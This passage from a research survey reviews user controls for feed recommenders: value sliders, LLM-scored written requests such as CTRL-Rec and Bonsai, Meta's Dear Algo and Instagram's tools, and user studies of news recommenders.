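Few people care about only one value. In a second study, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues gave 250 people a panel with a slider for each of the 19 values. Depending on their group, participants could move up to one, two, three, four, five or all 19 sliders, and they watched their feed change as they did so. When they were satisfied, they saw four new pairs of feeds, again with one ranked by their settings and the other in X's own order, and had to pick out the one ranked by their settings.

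| Participants | Picked out |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 63.4% |
| Moved exactly one slider | 72.6% |
| Moved more than one | 61.5% |
| Allowed to move all 19 | 61.0% |

Recognition fell when people went from one slider to several, but it did not clearly fall further with each extra slider. People with the full panel had a recognition rate of 61.0%, which means that if they either saw the difference or guessed, they saw it in only 22% of trials.

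Part of the difficulty may be that X's order already reflects a few of the user's values, which would make it harder than a random shuffle to tell apart from a value-ranked feed. When 69 other people compared their value-ranked feed with a random shuffle of the same posts, those with the full panel were right 69.4% of the time and those with one slider 71.1%.

The low rates don't mean that the sliders changed the feed too little. For the 47 people with the full panel, the researchers compared the two orders using Kendall's tau, which is the share of post pairs that both feeds put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If one feed shows posts A, B, C and another shows B, A, C, they agree on two of the three pairs and disagree on one, so tau is 2/3 − 1/3, or about 0.33. Identical feeds have a tau of 1, and reversed feeds have a tau of −1.

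The average tau over 188 feeds was 0.06, so the value-ranked feed and X's feed agreed on the order of about 53 in every 100 pairs of posts. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues interpret this as evidence that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. But a random shuffle would also have a tau of about 0, so the figure shows only that the sliders changed the order a great deal. The recognition tests provide the evidence that the new order reflected the values users chose.

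The direction of the change is also plausible. Pleasure and novelty were the most prominent values in X's ranking. The feeds people made for themselves boosted self-transcendence values, such as caring and equality, the most, and boosted self-enhancement and conservation values much less.

### Alexandria: 78 values to choose from

Schwartz's list does not include humour or accuracy. Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Alexandria*, built a browser extension for X with a much longer list of values. They began with 145 values from six sources, including three classic systems from psychology and social science, a list of values for recommenders, and studies of what people value on Reddit and on Weibo, a Chinese social network. They kept only the values that a reader could recognise in a single post, so they dropped "diversity of content" and "control over your recommender". After they merged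 values that tended to appear in the same posts, 78 remained.

To spare users from reading through 78 sliders before opening a feed, the extension first shows five very different values, such as "a world at peace" and "collectivism", and the user chooses whether to see more of each, see less of it or ignore it. It then suggests ten values similar to the ones the user liked. The full list is on a separate page, with sliders for the strength of each choice. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, scores each post 0, 1 or 2 on each chosen value, and the ranking uses the same weighted sum as Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' system. Re-ranking about 70 posts takes five to ten seconds.

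Kolluri and colleagues checked the model's scores on 12 of the values. The scores matched the average of five human raters 81.2% of the time on whether a value was present, with agreement ranging from 68.8% for "restraint" to 100% for basic needs such as food and sleep.

In interviews, 10 of 12 people preferred the full library to a list from a single source. The order may have affected this result, because everyone tried the single list first, and most people who tested Pilot's controls also preferred the version they tried second. A larger experiment avoided this problem by giving 44 people the full library and 213 people one of the six lists. Of the 84 people who said their single list lacked a value they wanted, 55 named one that the library has. Others named values that the library also lacks, such as "great wealth accumulation" and "queerness".

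| Value in the full library | Wanted more | Wanted less |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, informativeness | 72.7% | 15.9% |
| Usefulness | 56.8% | 18.2% |
| Wisdom | 54.5% | 20.5% |
| Cheerful | 50.0% | 4.5% |
| Tradition, history | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| Collectivism | 34.1% | 43.2% |
| Spam, reposts, bots | 9.1% | 43.2% |

Many of the popular choices are qualities of a good post rather than things people consider important in life. Almost anyone would ask for more useful posts and less spam, so a platform could reasonably make those changes for everyone. Sliders are more helpful for values people disagree on, such as tradition.

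People with the full library used about half of it, or 38 values on average, in a session of roughly ten minutes. It seems doubtful that they could have recognized the resulting feed, given how much recognition fell in Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' study when people moved more than one slider. Kolluri and colleagues gave the task to three AI models instead of the participants. Given the list of weights, the models picked the right feed 71.3% of the time on average.

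The library also changed how people used individual values. The average weight on "equality" was 0.50 when it was part of a single list but 0.07 in the full library. Kolluri and colleagues think the library let people be more precise, so they chose narrower values such as "broadminded" or "tolerance" instead. Each value may also have received less attention because there were 78 to choose from.

### Recognising a feed is not the same as wanting it

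Recognition tests show that a control has a noticeable effect, which many controls lack, but not that people like the result or would still like it after a month. A person can correctly identify the feed with more posts about tradition and still prefer the other one. Everyone in these experiments used the sliders in a single session, and both teams say longer studies are needed.

The closest evidence is for a different kind of control, in which users write what they want more or less of, such as "scientific fun facts". *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested this with a browser extension for YouTube Shorts on 15 people over ten days. The full version also prompts users with short questions while they watch, suggests new preferences based on what they do and regularly adjusts the feed. In the basic version, users have to remember to do all this themselves.

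People with the full version refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times for those with the basic version, some of whom forgot it existed. By the end, users wanted to see 49.3% of the videos in the full version's feeds and 20.3% of those in the basic version's. People would probably neglect sliders for values too, since these also rely on them returning to a settings page. A ten-day study of fifteen people can't show whether the reminders would become annoying, but the results suggest that a good first setting isn't enough.

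People may also want a balance across the whole feed, which scoring posts one at a time can't provide. When Kim and colleagues asked young adults to put together a news feed, the participants thought about the feed as a whole and tried to balance trustworthiness with relevance, or one perspective with another. Jeanne can use her weights to raise every post about caring, but not to request a few such posts among other things.

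### Posts that never reach the feed

Both systems only reorder posts that X has already selected. If Jeanne wants posts about connection to nature and X has supplied none, her slider does nothing. The first recognition test used only values that appeared in at least one of the person's posts, so we can infer little from it about values that are rare on X. A platform could do better by applying the weights when it retrieves posts, and a system that searches for new items on request could find some outside the feed.

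Changing the order of posts still affects what people read. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's popular feed with the same ten posts in different positions. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut the odds that someone would choose to read it by about 40%. Position didn't significantly affect how relevant, trustworthy or well made people thought the post was, and few people said the order had influenced them. Jeanne's weights could therefore change what she reads even if they add no posts to the pool.

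### Expressing a value without serving it

One of the two examples that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues gave GPT-4o is a post about snipers shooting people who carry white flags, including a child. The researchers scored it 6 for caring because its writer is appalled by the deaths. The score is reasonable, but someone who raises "caring" in the hope of a kinder feed may be surprised to get reports of war crimes.

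In the annotation guide for *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (2024), a study of Reddit, a sentence that violates a value still counts as expressing it, and annotators mark separately whether the sentence supports or opposes the value. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' scale is meant to give 0 to posts that contradict a value, which avoids some errors. But the scale doesn't distinguish a post that condemns cruelty from one that describes an act of kindness, since both support caring.

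This may explain why, in Alexandria, slightly more people asked for less of "a world at peace" (41%) than for more of it (39%). Those who asked for less probably expected posts about peace to be about war, rather than being against peace itself. One of 13 people who talked through their choices for Jahanbakhsh and colleagues lowered "connection to nature" for a similar reason. She cared about nature but thought people on Twitter would only "amplify the worst part of it".

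A post can also serve a value without expressing it. A notice of a council planning meeting would probably score 0 on all 19 values, but a reader may need it to take part in local life. Ranking by values would put it below any post with a positive score, including a stranger's speech about civic duty. A reader who wants council news would be better off with a topic filter, perhaps combined with values to choose among the council stories. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also suggest a button for marking a post that "aligns with my values", which would let people correct the system without working out which slider caused the problem.

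### Seeing oneself through sliders

König (2022), in *Challenges in enabling user control over algorithm-based services*, objects to such controls even if they work. An algorithm can follow people's values only if they first express them in a form it can compute, so they have to ask themselves how much diversity, popularity or negativity they want and test which settings feel right. König calls this "a sort of psychometric test that users administer to themselves". Over time, he argues, people learn to see themselves through the system's metrics, much as people who wear fitness trackers may come to judge their bodies by the numbers. They can't opt out, because keeping the default weights is also a choice. The companies that offer these controls make money from data about people, and each setting gives them more to collect.

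Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' experiments fit this description closely. Participants took a psychometric test, and the second group then rated what they cared about in steps of 0.25.

König concedes that the process can help people reach more considered preferences, though he doubts that many would use it that way. Some people do seem to use it that way. One person who tried Alexandria saw the value "obedient", thought of videos that celebrate submissive wives, and realised that she didn't want them. Writing down weights similarly led the food charity volunteer to decide that an organisation's size should not count.

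People probably also don't set the sliders to describe themselves. In Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' second study, the average correlation between a person's slider settings and their answers to the values questionnaire was only 0.39. One participant in the think-aloud sessions raised "achievement" because it brought up posts about AI, and the woman who lowered "connection to nature" still cared about it. These people were using the sliders to change what they saw, but they did so for less than an hour. König is concerned about habits that form over years, which nobody has yet studied.

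Ordinary engagement ranking also reduces people to numbers, without showing them the numbers or letting them object. A visible slider improves on that, although König could reply that a platform will probably keep the hidden profile and add the sliders to it.

Compass lets users describe their values in their own words, so they never have to choose between a 0.5 and a 0.75. But the system still turns their words into criteria and checks each video against them, and users have to answer questions far more often than they would with a settings page. König considers a system that learns values from behaviour instead, and notes that it might learn to satisfy desires a person would rather not indulge. He would prefer one that also learns which desires people want to have, but doubts that anyone can build it yet.

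His worry about data is easier to address. Alexandria sends a user's chosen values and the posts in their feed to OpenAI, which scores the posts. Kolluri and colleagues suggest running the model on the user's own computer instead, so that the record of what they care about never has to leave it.

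## Steering recommendations with written requests

A reader who wants council news could write, "Tell me what my council decides, but skip routine planning notices." No topic box or value slider covers all of that. An LLM can interpret the request and judge whether an item fits it, but a large platform may have billions of items, too many for an LLM to check each time somebody types a request. Having the LLM check only the items already in the feed takes much less computation, but then a request can't bring in anything new.

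### CTRL-Rec: adding the request to the score

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, describe a way for requests to work inside an ordinary recommender. They keep the usual weighted sum of predicted clicks, likes and other signals, and add one term:

score(u,i,r) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(u,i) + w_control v(u,i,r)

Here, r is the request, v(u,i,r) is how satisfied user u would be with item i given that request, and w_control is the weight on the request. The system still needs the original sum because people mention only a few of their preferences. Someone who asks for council news may also enjoy football reports, and the system has to infer that from their behaviour.

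With a high enough weight, the new term would put the council story first in the news app, as the predicted survey answers did, but this term depends on what the reader has asked for. Platforms usually choose such weights by experiment, though Carroll and colleagues note that a platform could let each user set this one.

In their own experiments, which used films, they combined ranks instead of raw scores. They ordered all the films by predicted engagement and again by fit with the request, then took a weighted average of each film's two positions. This worked better than adding the scores, probably because the two sets of scores are spread so differently.

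Suppose three stories score 0.90, 0.50 and 0.10 for engagement, and 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06 for fit. Adding the scores with equal weight makes the order depend almost entirely on engagement, because the fit scores differ so little. If we add ranks instead, the first story is first for engagement and last for fit, and the third story is the reverse. All three stories tie at equal weights, so a slight change in the weights decides whether the first or the third ranks higher overall.

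However, a rank shows only that an item fits the request better than the items below it, not how well it fits. For the request "Movies with a green ogre", CTRL-Rec returned two *Shrek* films followed by *Kung Fu Panda*, *Jumanji* and *Hook*, which have no green ogres. A news app that worked this way would still fill the screen if a user asked for council news on a day when there was none, so it would need a minimum score for fit or a message that it had found nothing.

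### Comparing one request with every item

CTRL-Rec avoids most of the cost of an LLM by using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model produces from a text or other item, arranged so that comparing two lists shows how closely the items are related. CTRL-Rec uses two embedding models, one for requests and one for items:

v(u,i,r) ≈ f(u,r) · g(i)

The model f, which is unrelated to the engagement predictions fₖ, turns the user and the request into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The model g does the same for an item. The dot stands for the dot product, the same kind of sum used to score posts by a user's chosen values. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. If f turns the user and the request for council news into (0.9, 0.1), and g turns the council story into (0.8, 0.2), the fit is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The fit for a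 celebrity story at (0.1, 0.9) is only 0.18.

The operator can compute g(i) for every item in advance. When the reader types a request, the system computes one new embedding and compares it with the stored ones. The comparison is quick enough to cover the whole catalogue, so the request can affect retrieval as well as ranking. X's retrieval stage already compares embeddings in much the same way to match users with posts. Carroll and colleagues estimate that with 10 million items and 1,000 people making requests at once, the embedding method takes at least 100 million times less computing than asking an LLM about every item.

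To train the two models, the researchers needed many examples of requests paired with films that do or don't fit them. They took about 87,000 films from MovieLens and had one LLM summarise each film. A second LLM wrote requests in ten styles, from simple ones to "Horror from 1990s BUT NOT zombies". A third scored how well randomly chosen films matched each request. The researchers then trained the embedding models on 220,000 of these examples so that the dot product came close to the third LLM's score.

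No person checked the scores, so the embedding models may have learned the LLM's mistakes. Most of the films were also well known, and the LLMs had probably been trained on text about them. Carroll and colleagues did not test the method on news that no one had covered yet, such as a story about that morning's council meeting.

Under the formula, a request such as "Never show me celebrities" lowers the scores of celebrity stories, but one with enough predicted clicks could still appear. Carroll and colleagues mention strict filters as another way to combine the two kinds of preference. They leave requests about the whole feed, such as "half council news, half sport", to future work because the method scores one item at a time.

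### Reachability

A control is of little use if no setting produces the feed a person wants. Researchers use the term reachability for whether a user can get to a given feed, in this case by writing a request.

Carroll and colleagues tested this by simulation. They picked pairs of MovieLens users at random and took the ten films that an engagement-based recommender would show each of them. They then tried to make the first user's list resemble the second's, first with filters for genre and decade, then with filters and written requests together. They tried filter combinations based on the genres and decades in the second user's list and kept the best. An LLM played the user and wrote the requests. It compared the current list with the target and wrote a request, repeating this up to three times from each starting set of filters.

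Filters alone removed much of the distance between two lists, especially when the lists were very different. Written requests then cut the remaining distance by up to about 45% for the pairs that started furthest apart and by about 30% for the closest pairs. The researchers measured distance between the two lists' average embeddings, so lists could move closer without sharing any films. The number of shared films also generally rose, but it fell in one group of distant pairs.

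This shows that useful requests exist and that an LLM can find them when it is given the target list. A person has no such list and may give up after one attempt. The targets were also lists that the recommender already gave to somebody, so a feed unlike anyone else's might be harder to reach.

### Nineteen Letterboxd users

Carroll and colleagues then tested CTRL-Rec with 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating website. Each person spent eight minutes looking for films using only filters and eight minutes using both filters and written requests, in varying order. The recommendations drew on their Letterboxd ratings. Participants answered the first five questions on a scale from 1 to 7.

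| Measure | With requests | Filters only | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to control | 5.4 | 4.4 | Yes |
| Could express preferences | 6.2 | 3.2 | Yes |
| Satisfied with recommendations | 5.7 | 4.9 | Yes |
| Took a lot of effort | 3.6 | 3.4 | No |
| Found the filters valuable | 4.2 | 6.1 | Yes |
| Films marked "Interested" | 16% | 14% | No |
| Films marked "Watched" | 5% | 15% | Yes |

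The evidence is strongest for ease of expression. One participant knew the "vibe" they wanted but could not assign it to a genre. Another started with a detailed request, then deliberately made it vaguer so that she would not get exactly what she had asked for. The results for control and satisfaction were barely statistically significant, and participants could see which version had the text box. Even a fake slider can make people slightly more satisfied with a feed, so a text box that did nothing might have produced part of these gains.

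A placebo effect would less easily explain the fall in recommendations of films people had already seen. A system could also cause this fall by recommending obscure films that nobody wants, but then the share marked "Interested" should have dropped, and it did not.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that CTRL-Rec improves control "without reducing engagement", but their study of 19 people is too small to rule out a reduction. A non-significant result in a small sample is consistent with no difference, but also with many other differences. Suppose the change in the share of films marked "Interested" typically varied by 12 percentage points between participants. The 95% confidence interval would then run from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 8. A loss of 4 points from a base of 14% would remove more than a quarter of the likes, and large platforms care about changes of less than 1%.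 Pressing "Interested" during an eight-minute session is also a poor guide to whether people will come back next month.

The study also gave the request an extreme weight of 0.995. If the two weights add up to 1, predicted engagement had a weight of only 0.005. Even so, in a ranking of 87,000 films, moving from the worst to the best place for engagement would offset a drop of more than 400 places for fit with the request, so a person's history could help decide which of several hundred matching films came first. Because the study tried only this one weight, its results don't show how an operator should balance what people ask for against what they click on.

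### Bonsai: building a feed from a description

CTRL-Rec changes an existing recommender, so only that recommender's operator can implement it. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) instead builds new feeds for Bluesky, where people outside the company can publish their own. Bonsai doesn't predict which posts a user will engage with. If the user asks for popular posts, it counts everyone's likes, reposts and replies.

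The user starts by describing a feed in ordinary language. Bonsai then works in four stages:

1. Planning. An LLM turns the description into suggested sources, such as accounts, hashtags, searches and existing feeds, and into short rules about what to include or limit. The user can edit all of these.
2. Sourcing. Bonsai collects up to 100 posts from each source, going back four days for the first version of the feed. After that, it looks for new posts every 30 minutes.
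3. Curating. The LLM scores each post from 0 to 10 against the rules. Posts the user strongly prefers get 8 to 10, posts no rule mentions get 3 or 4, and posts that break a "never show" rule get 0 and disappear.
4. Ranking. Bonsai ranks the posts by relevance, recency and popularity, and combines the three rankings with the Borda rule, as the food charity's algorithm did with its participants' rankings. The user chooses among four presets with different weights.

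For the reader who wants council news, the planner might suggest the council's account and those of two local reporters, with "routine planning notices" as a topic to show less often. The reader could add a third reporter before the feed goes live. Seeing these suggestions makes a wrong interpretation easier to catch than in CTRL-Rec, which turns the request into a list of numbers that people can't interpret. But Bonsai needs an LLM to score every post it collects, which would be expensive for a large network.

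Fifteen Bluesky users tried Bonsai for a median of 11 days in the summer of 2025 and built 36 feeds. Twenty of the feeds covered at least two topics, and 15 had instructions to filter something out. Many requests went beyond subject matter. One person wanted to see research posts from the people they followed without seeing those people's political posts. They had tried muting 30 keywords, which didn't work, but they were able to get this feed with Bonsai.

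To check the results, the researchers gave seven people the instructions behind 14 randomly chosen feeds and had each judge 60 posts. The judges rated 70% of the posts as relevant or better, 16% as irrelevant, and 7% as posts that Bonsai should have excluded. At that rate, four or five posts in a feed of 20 would be irrelevant or wrongly included. The judges had not written the instructions, and the people who did may have had more in mind than they wrote down.

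Some participants liked being able to use Bluesky without worrying about how their behaviour would affect their feed. One explained that a like or a reply often means something other than "I want to see this more". Others had felt obliged to follow colleagues whose posts they did not want to read. With Bonsai, following someone no longer meant seeing their posts.

Writing the instructions also made some people uneasy. One wanted to see less about a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write this down when the people living through the conflict could not avoid it. Another accepted that an ordinary feed also creates an echo chamber, but felt worse about creating one through written instructions. People may therefore avoid writing down preferences that they freely express by scrolling past a post.

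Participants often made their first feed with Bonsai in minutes. One experienced feed builder thought the same job would have taken hours with other tools. Four participants then put in considerable effort and found it worthwhile. Five made few changes because the first feed was good enough. The other six were disappointed by the first feed and either stopped using it or built a different one.

One of those six had asked for local people and for accounts followed by people they already followed. Bonsai had no data on accounts' locations or who followed whom, but it made suggestions anyway. Unlike a menu, which shows the available options, a text box accepts any request, even one the system can't fulfil. El Malki and colleagues agree that future versions should state their limits more clearly.

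All but one of the participants were academics, and all were regular Bluesky users willing to spend time on a feed. People less used to writing precise instructions would probably get less from Bonsai.

### Interviews about what people want

One Bonsai user said that people know a good feed when they see it, borrowing a judge's famous remark about pornography. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* argues that the difficulty of describing a good feed in advance is a major reason custom feeds remain uncommon. People write down a broad topic but forget to say what would spoil the feed, because they don't think of it until they see it.

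The researchers built an LLM interviewer that asks one question at a time, with examples. It asks first about the feed's purpose, then about topics, then about qualities such as tone. After each answer, people say whether the preference is mild, ordinary or essential. One participant had asked for "current events and what is happening in my community". The interviewer asked which region that meant, and the answer, northeast Ohio, gave the system something to search for. The participant later preferred the feed built from the interview for its local focus, while the feed built from the original description contained irrelevant weather alerts.

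The interviewer then writes a detailed specification, which the user can correct. An LLM uses it first to discard irrelevant posts and then to rate the rest. When the researchers combined these steps, posts on excluded subjects could score well if they had the right tone.

In the experiment, 400 Americans each described a feed in their own words. Half then went through the interview. The other half wrote a second description after reading a list of things to consider, including the feed's purpose and what to avoid. Everyone compared the feed from their first description with the feed from their second attempt, side by side and in random order.

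| Second attempt | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written advice | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The second group is a useful control. Written advice made no significant difference for them, and several could hardly tell their two feeds apart. If people simply favoured whichever feed they had spent more time on, the advice should have helped too.

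The gains from the interview were modest. The share of posts people liked rose from 50% in their first feed to 56% in the interview feed, and the share they disliked fell from 28% to 22%. In a feed of 20 posts, that means about one more post they liked and one fewer they disliked. People who had been interviewed also generally rated posts more harshly, including those in their first feed. The researchers think the interview may have made people reflect on what they wanted. People may also have expected more after answering so many questions.

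For some people, the interview made the feed worse. Many who preferred their first feed found the interview feed repetitive or too narrow. One person who had asked for *Star Wars* posts got fewer of them after adding other preferences. The system had only 20,000 posts to choose from, and the interviewer had no information about what they contained, so it could encourage people to ask for combinations that few posts matched. A larger pool would help, and so would telling people how many posts match before they add another condition.

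Participants often repeated the interviewer's suggestions, sometimes by copying and pasting them. The researchers see this as a normal part of forming a preference, but it gives whoever designs the interviewer some influence over what people ask for. If the suggestions for a local feed always mention restaurants and never the council, fewer people will think of the council. An operator could limit this influence by varying the suggestions at random and checking whether people's requests change with them.

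The interview took longer than writing a description, but participants found it slightly less frustrating and felt more successful. They all judged their feeds in a single session, so the study can't show whether a detailed specification would still suit them a month later.

### Requests on the large platforms

Users of Threads, Meta's text-based social network, used to jokingly post messages asking the algorithm for better recommendations. *Threads Turns ‘Dear Algo’ Meme Into Official Feature* (Small, 2026) describes how Meta turned these posts into a working control, starting in the US, the UK, Australia and New Zealand. According to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026), users write "Dear Algo" in a public post, followed by what they want to see more or less of.

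Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'* reports that a request has to be approved before it takes effect and then lasts three days. Anyone who reposts a request asks for the same change in their own feed. The short limit suits someone following a basketball game and prevents the buildup of old instructions that Pilot's designers called preference debt. But a reader who always wants council news would have to repeat the request about ten times a month. The head of Threads told the magazine that engaging with the requested posts should lead the main algorithm to keep showing such posts. A reader who wants a lasting change therefore still has to click on council stories, which written requests were supposed to make unnecessary.

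Making requests public also means that someone who wants to see less about miscarriage or gambling has to announce it to everyone. If some of Bonsai's users felt uncomfortable writing such wishes in private, many people will probably not publish them.

In June 2026, Threads added "Your Algo", which lets people choose whether a request lasts one, three or seven days.

Instagram's "Your Algorithm" gives people an AI-generated summary of the interests behind their recommendations and lets them add or remove topics. Instagram introduced it for Reels in December 2025 and later extended it to the Explore page and the main feed (The Next Web, *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app*, 2026). It accepts specific interests, such as "rescue dogs" or "parenting humor", but an Engadget reporter's request for "posts from people I follow" returned "no results found" (*You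 can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, 2026). Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, said that Instagram was working on requests about people, moods and types of content.

Facebook followed in October 2026 with a chatbot prompt that lets people add or remove interests (Hutchinson, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, 2026). The prompts apply to both the main feed and Reels, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Launches Prompt-Based Feed, Reels Customization* (2026).

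YouTube began testing a feed based on a written prompt in November 2025, and TikTok had sliders for broad topics, such as travel and sport, by 2025. X lets people mute words, which helps them avoid a subject but not find one. Bluesky leaves much of the work of building feed controls to outside developers, whose tools include Bonsai, Pilot and MySky.

The experiments with CTRL-Rec, Bonsai and the interviewer are weak evidence of how well the big platforms' tools work, because the companies may use different methods. PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* points out that Meta did not disclose how much weight a Dear Algo request gets against other signals, or what happens when two requests conflict. If that weight, which CTRL-Rec calls w_control, is small, a request for council news might add only one post a day, and the user could easily think the request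 had done nothing.

Outside researchers could measure the effect without Meta's help. Volunteers could install a browser extension that records their feeds, as Milli and colleagues' participants did on Twitter. The researchers would then ask a random half of the volunteers to request more council news. They would count the council posts in every volunteer's feed before and during the three days, and again afterward to see whether the request had any lasting effect.

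Few people may use these tools. Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* predicts that "People won't use it, of course", and similar controls have rarely attracted more than a few percent of users. In June 2026, Mosseri showed prototypes that would make Instagram's tool easier to reach, including one that opens when people pull down on the feed. The most popular comments on his post asked Instagram to show people posts from the accounts they follow, which is similar to the request that Engadget's reporter could not get the tool to accept.

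## News recommenders tested with readers

People open a news app partly to learn things they would not have thought to ask for. A reader who wants council news still expects to hear about a flood or a change of government, so a recommender that followed requests too closely could leave readers less informed than they want to be. Readers in several of the studies below raised this worry, usually as a fear of missing something or getting stuck in a bubble.

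Most of these researchers showed people a prototype or a set of recommendations and asked what they thought. This works well for learning what readers hope for and what makes them suspicious, but less well for learning how a control changes the news they receive.

### Six algorithms on a Dutch news site

For *Designing for the Better by Taking Users into Account* (2019), Harambam, Bountouridis and colleagues demonstrated a prototype news site on a big screen to four focus groups, with a total of 21 Dutch news readers aged 20 to 65. The left side of the page showed a fixed set of headlines in an editor's order, and the right side showed nine recommended stories. Users could change the recommender's input with topic sliders next to a summary of their reading history, choose which of six algorithms processed it, and filter the finished list. Each change immediately produced a new list.

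The researchers used placeholder text for the articles so that people would judge the controls and not the news. Each article had a title, a topic (politics, sport or entertainment) and separate counts of how many people with similar and dissimilar reading histories had read it.

| Algorithm | How it ordered the stories |
|---|---|
| Collaborative filtering | Most read by similar readers first |
| Content-based | The topic that dominates the person's history first |
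| Random | No particular order |
| Explorer | Most read by dissimilar readers, and least read by similar ones, first |
| Diplomat | Alternates between the favourites of similar and dissimilar readers |
| Wizard | Random order, presented as surprising news |

Suppose the news app offers four stories to a reader with a long history of celebrity news. The counts are invented.

| Story | Similar readers | Dissimilar readers | Place under Explorer | Place under Diplomat |
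|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity | 20 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Football | 15 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Local council | 3 | 12 | 2 | 4 |
| Farm prices | 1 | 20 | 1 | 2 |

The Explorer reverses the reader's usual list. The Diplomat alternates between the top stories among similar readers and the top stories among dissimilar readers, starting with the similar group. The reader who wants council news would do better with the Explorer, but only because people unlike them happen to read about the council.

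The prototype's label for the Diplomat promised news from "the other ideological side", but neither count measures ideology. A reader with different interests, such as a farmer who follows crop prices, does not necessarily hold opposing political views. One participant asked how the Diplomat could know their political leaning, and the prototype had no way to tell. Another, who was interested in politics, hoped that the Wizard would find them a review of a good political film, but its random order could do that only by chance. Because the prototype used placeholder articles, participants could not find out that these two algorithms would disappoint them.

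### What the Dutch readers valued and distrusted

Many participants liked seeing a summary of what they read. Some didn't know how their clicks were divided between topics and were curious to find out. One said it was refreshing "to see how they see me". Participants also wanted to use the summary to change their habits, such as by spending less time on gossip. One liked seeing their actual behaviour next to their ambitions, such as reading more about art, with a slider to act on the difference. Another wanted a comparison every three months to see whether their interests had changed or they were stuck.

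Participants responded most enthusiastically to the menu of algorithms, partly because using it took a single click. Some found the Explorer, Diplomat and Wizard inviting, while others preferred the algorithms with technical names because they understood what those did. One participant thought it dangerous to let people choose news from their own circle. Another replied that choosing to enter a filter bubble was at least better than being pushed into one without knowing.

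Readers were less sure how the site worked behind the controls. One expected the controls to give only an "illusion of transparency and control" over a business that makes money from personal data. Others asked whether the site tracked them when they were logged out, or bought data from Facebook. Letting readers choose an algorithm raised a different doubt, because someone else had still decided what counted as broad news.

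The topic sliders confused participants, who asked whether turning politics down would make the system forget how much politics they had read. One said they would find it very odd if the old history still counted. Many real recommenders would still count it, so the sliders would violate that person's expectations even while working as designed. Some participants suggested starting each slider at a level based on the person's past reading and letting them adjust it from there, which would make the link between the sliders and their history clearer.

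The filters were the least popular control. Participants confused them with the topic sliders, and several pointed out that a filter only rearranges stories the system has already chosen. One said it gave them control "just over the ranking". With only nine stories in the list, a filter for politics might leave two or three. Some still found the filters handy on days when they wanted one subject quickly.

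Harambam and colleagues recruited people through a publisher's reader panel and a student panel, and some clearly already had strong views on the subject. The groups were meant to bring out a range of opinions, so they can't show how common any of them is. Participants also had to guess how they would behave later. Several expected to use the algorithms only when they had time to sit down with the news, and one said "on a Saturday afternoon, not on weekdays". If they are right, the publisher's default will still select most of what they read. Use would also depend on where the choice of algorithm appears. One participant called having to open a menu each time "one click too far".

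### Seeing why, and being able to change it

In *'Transparency is Meant for Control' and Vice Versa* (2022), Belgian researchers Storms, Alvarado and Monteiro-Krebs asked 11 Facebook users to design recommender controls. The participants kept a diary of news in their feeds for a week and then attended two workshops.

In the first workshop, participants wrote down what data they thought Facebook used to rank posts. They sorted their notes into data they had knowingly provided, such as their age, data Facebook had derived from their activity on the site, and data whose use they considered abuse, such as location and private messages. Two people suspected that Facebook listened through their phones, although the moderators told them there was no evidence for it. Participants disagreed about which uses were legitimate. One felt that "clicking on a link should remain private", but nearly every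 news recommender tracks clicks.

In the second workshop, the researchers gave participants cards with goals, such as showing how the system weighted a story, and cards with interface parts, such as dials. Participants combined the cards and sketched designs. Nearly everyone wanted to know why stories appeared in a particular order, and they wanted to be able to act on the answer. One said it would be frustrating to get the information and not be able to change anything, and another said that transparency "is meant for control".

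The team turned the sketches into a clickable mock-up of an app called News For You, which 24 other people tried on a laptop.

| Feature | What it did | How testers reacted |
|---|---|---|
| "Why this?" button | Showed which categories an article shared with the reader's profile, and linked to a page for editing them | Most cared more about changing the list, and wanted reasons mainly when something went wrong |
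| Scores and sliders | Showed each story's score, with sliders for recency, popularity and topics | The scores confused people; about half were eager to use the sliders, while others found them too much work |
| Thumbs up and down | Asked for more or fewer similar stories | Simple, but most couldn't tell what "similar" meant or how much a press would do |
| Privacy hub | Linked a plain-language privacy notice directly to the settings | An improvement on the usual notice, but almost everyone preferred to go to the settings directly |

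People in the workshops had found transparency useless without control, and the testers found control useless without transparency. One said that before turning the sliders, "I really need to know how it works". Another disliked trivial political stories but wanted serious ones, and could not tell whether a thumbs-down would remove both. A reader who wants council decisions but not planning notices would have the same problem.

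A good explanation has to describe the system in terms that readers can also use to instruct it. Unlike a raw score of 0.73, "We showed you this because it is about politics" does this, provided readers can also tell the app that the problem was the article's trivial tone and not the politics.

Controls may also stop people from asking questions. One tester believed she knew where the suggestions came from because she could configure everything herself. Testers were confident that they would notice if the app ignored their settings, but Storms and colleagues suspect that they overestimated their ability to do so, especially with a panel of sliders. The suspicion is reasonable, since other researchers have found placebo effects with fake controls, but a mock-up can't settle it. The testers were also an unusual group, since 15 of the 24 were social science students.

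*NewsViz* describes a news recommender that shows the whole range of news as a treemap, a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles for different subjects. Readers change their feed by adjusting the map. In a test with 63 people, the map gave a stronger feeling of control than sliders did, and both versions scored well for transparency, recommendation quality and satisfaction. The map might also make a complicated profile easier to handle or help readers notice a subject they had forgotten to ask for, but these results don't show that it does either.

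### Readers who blame themselves

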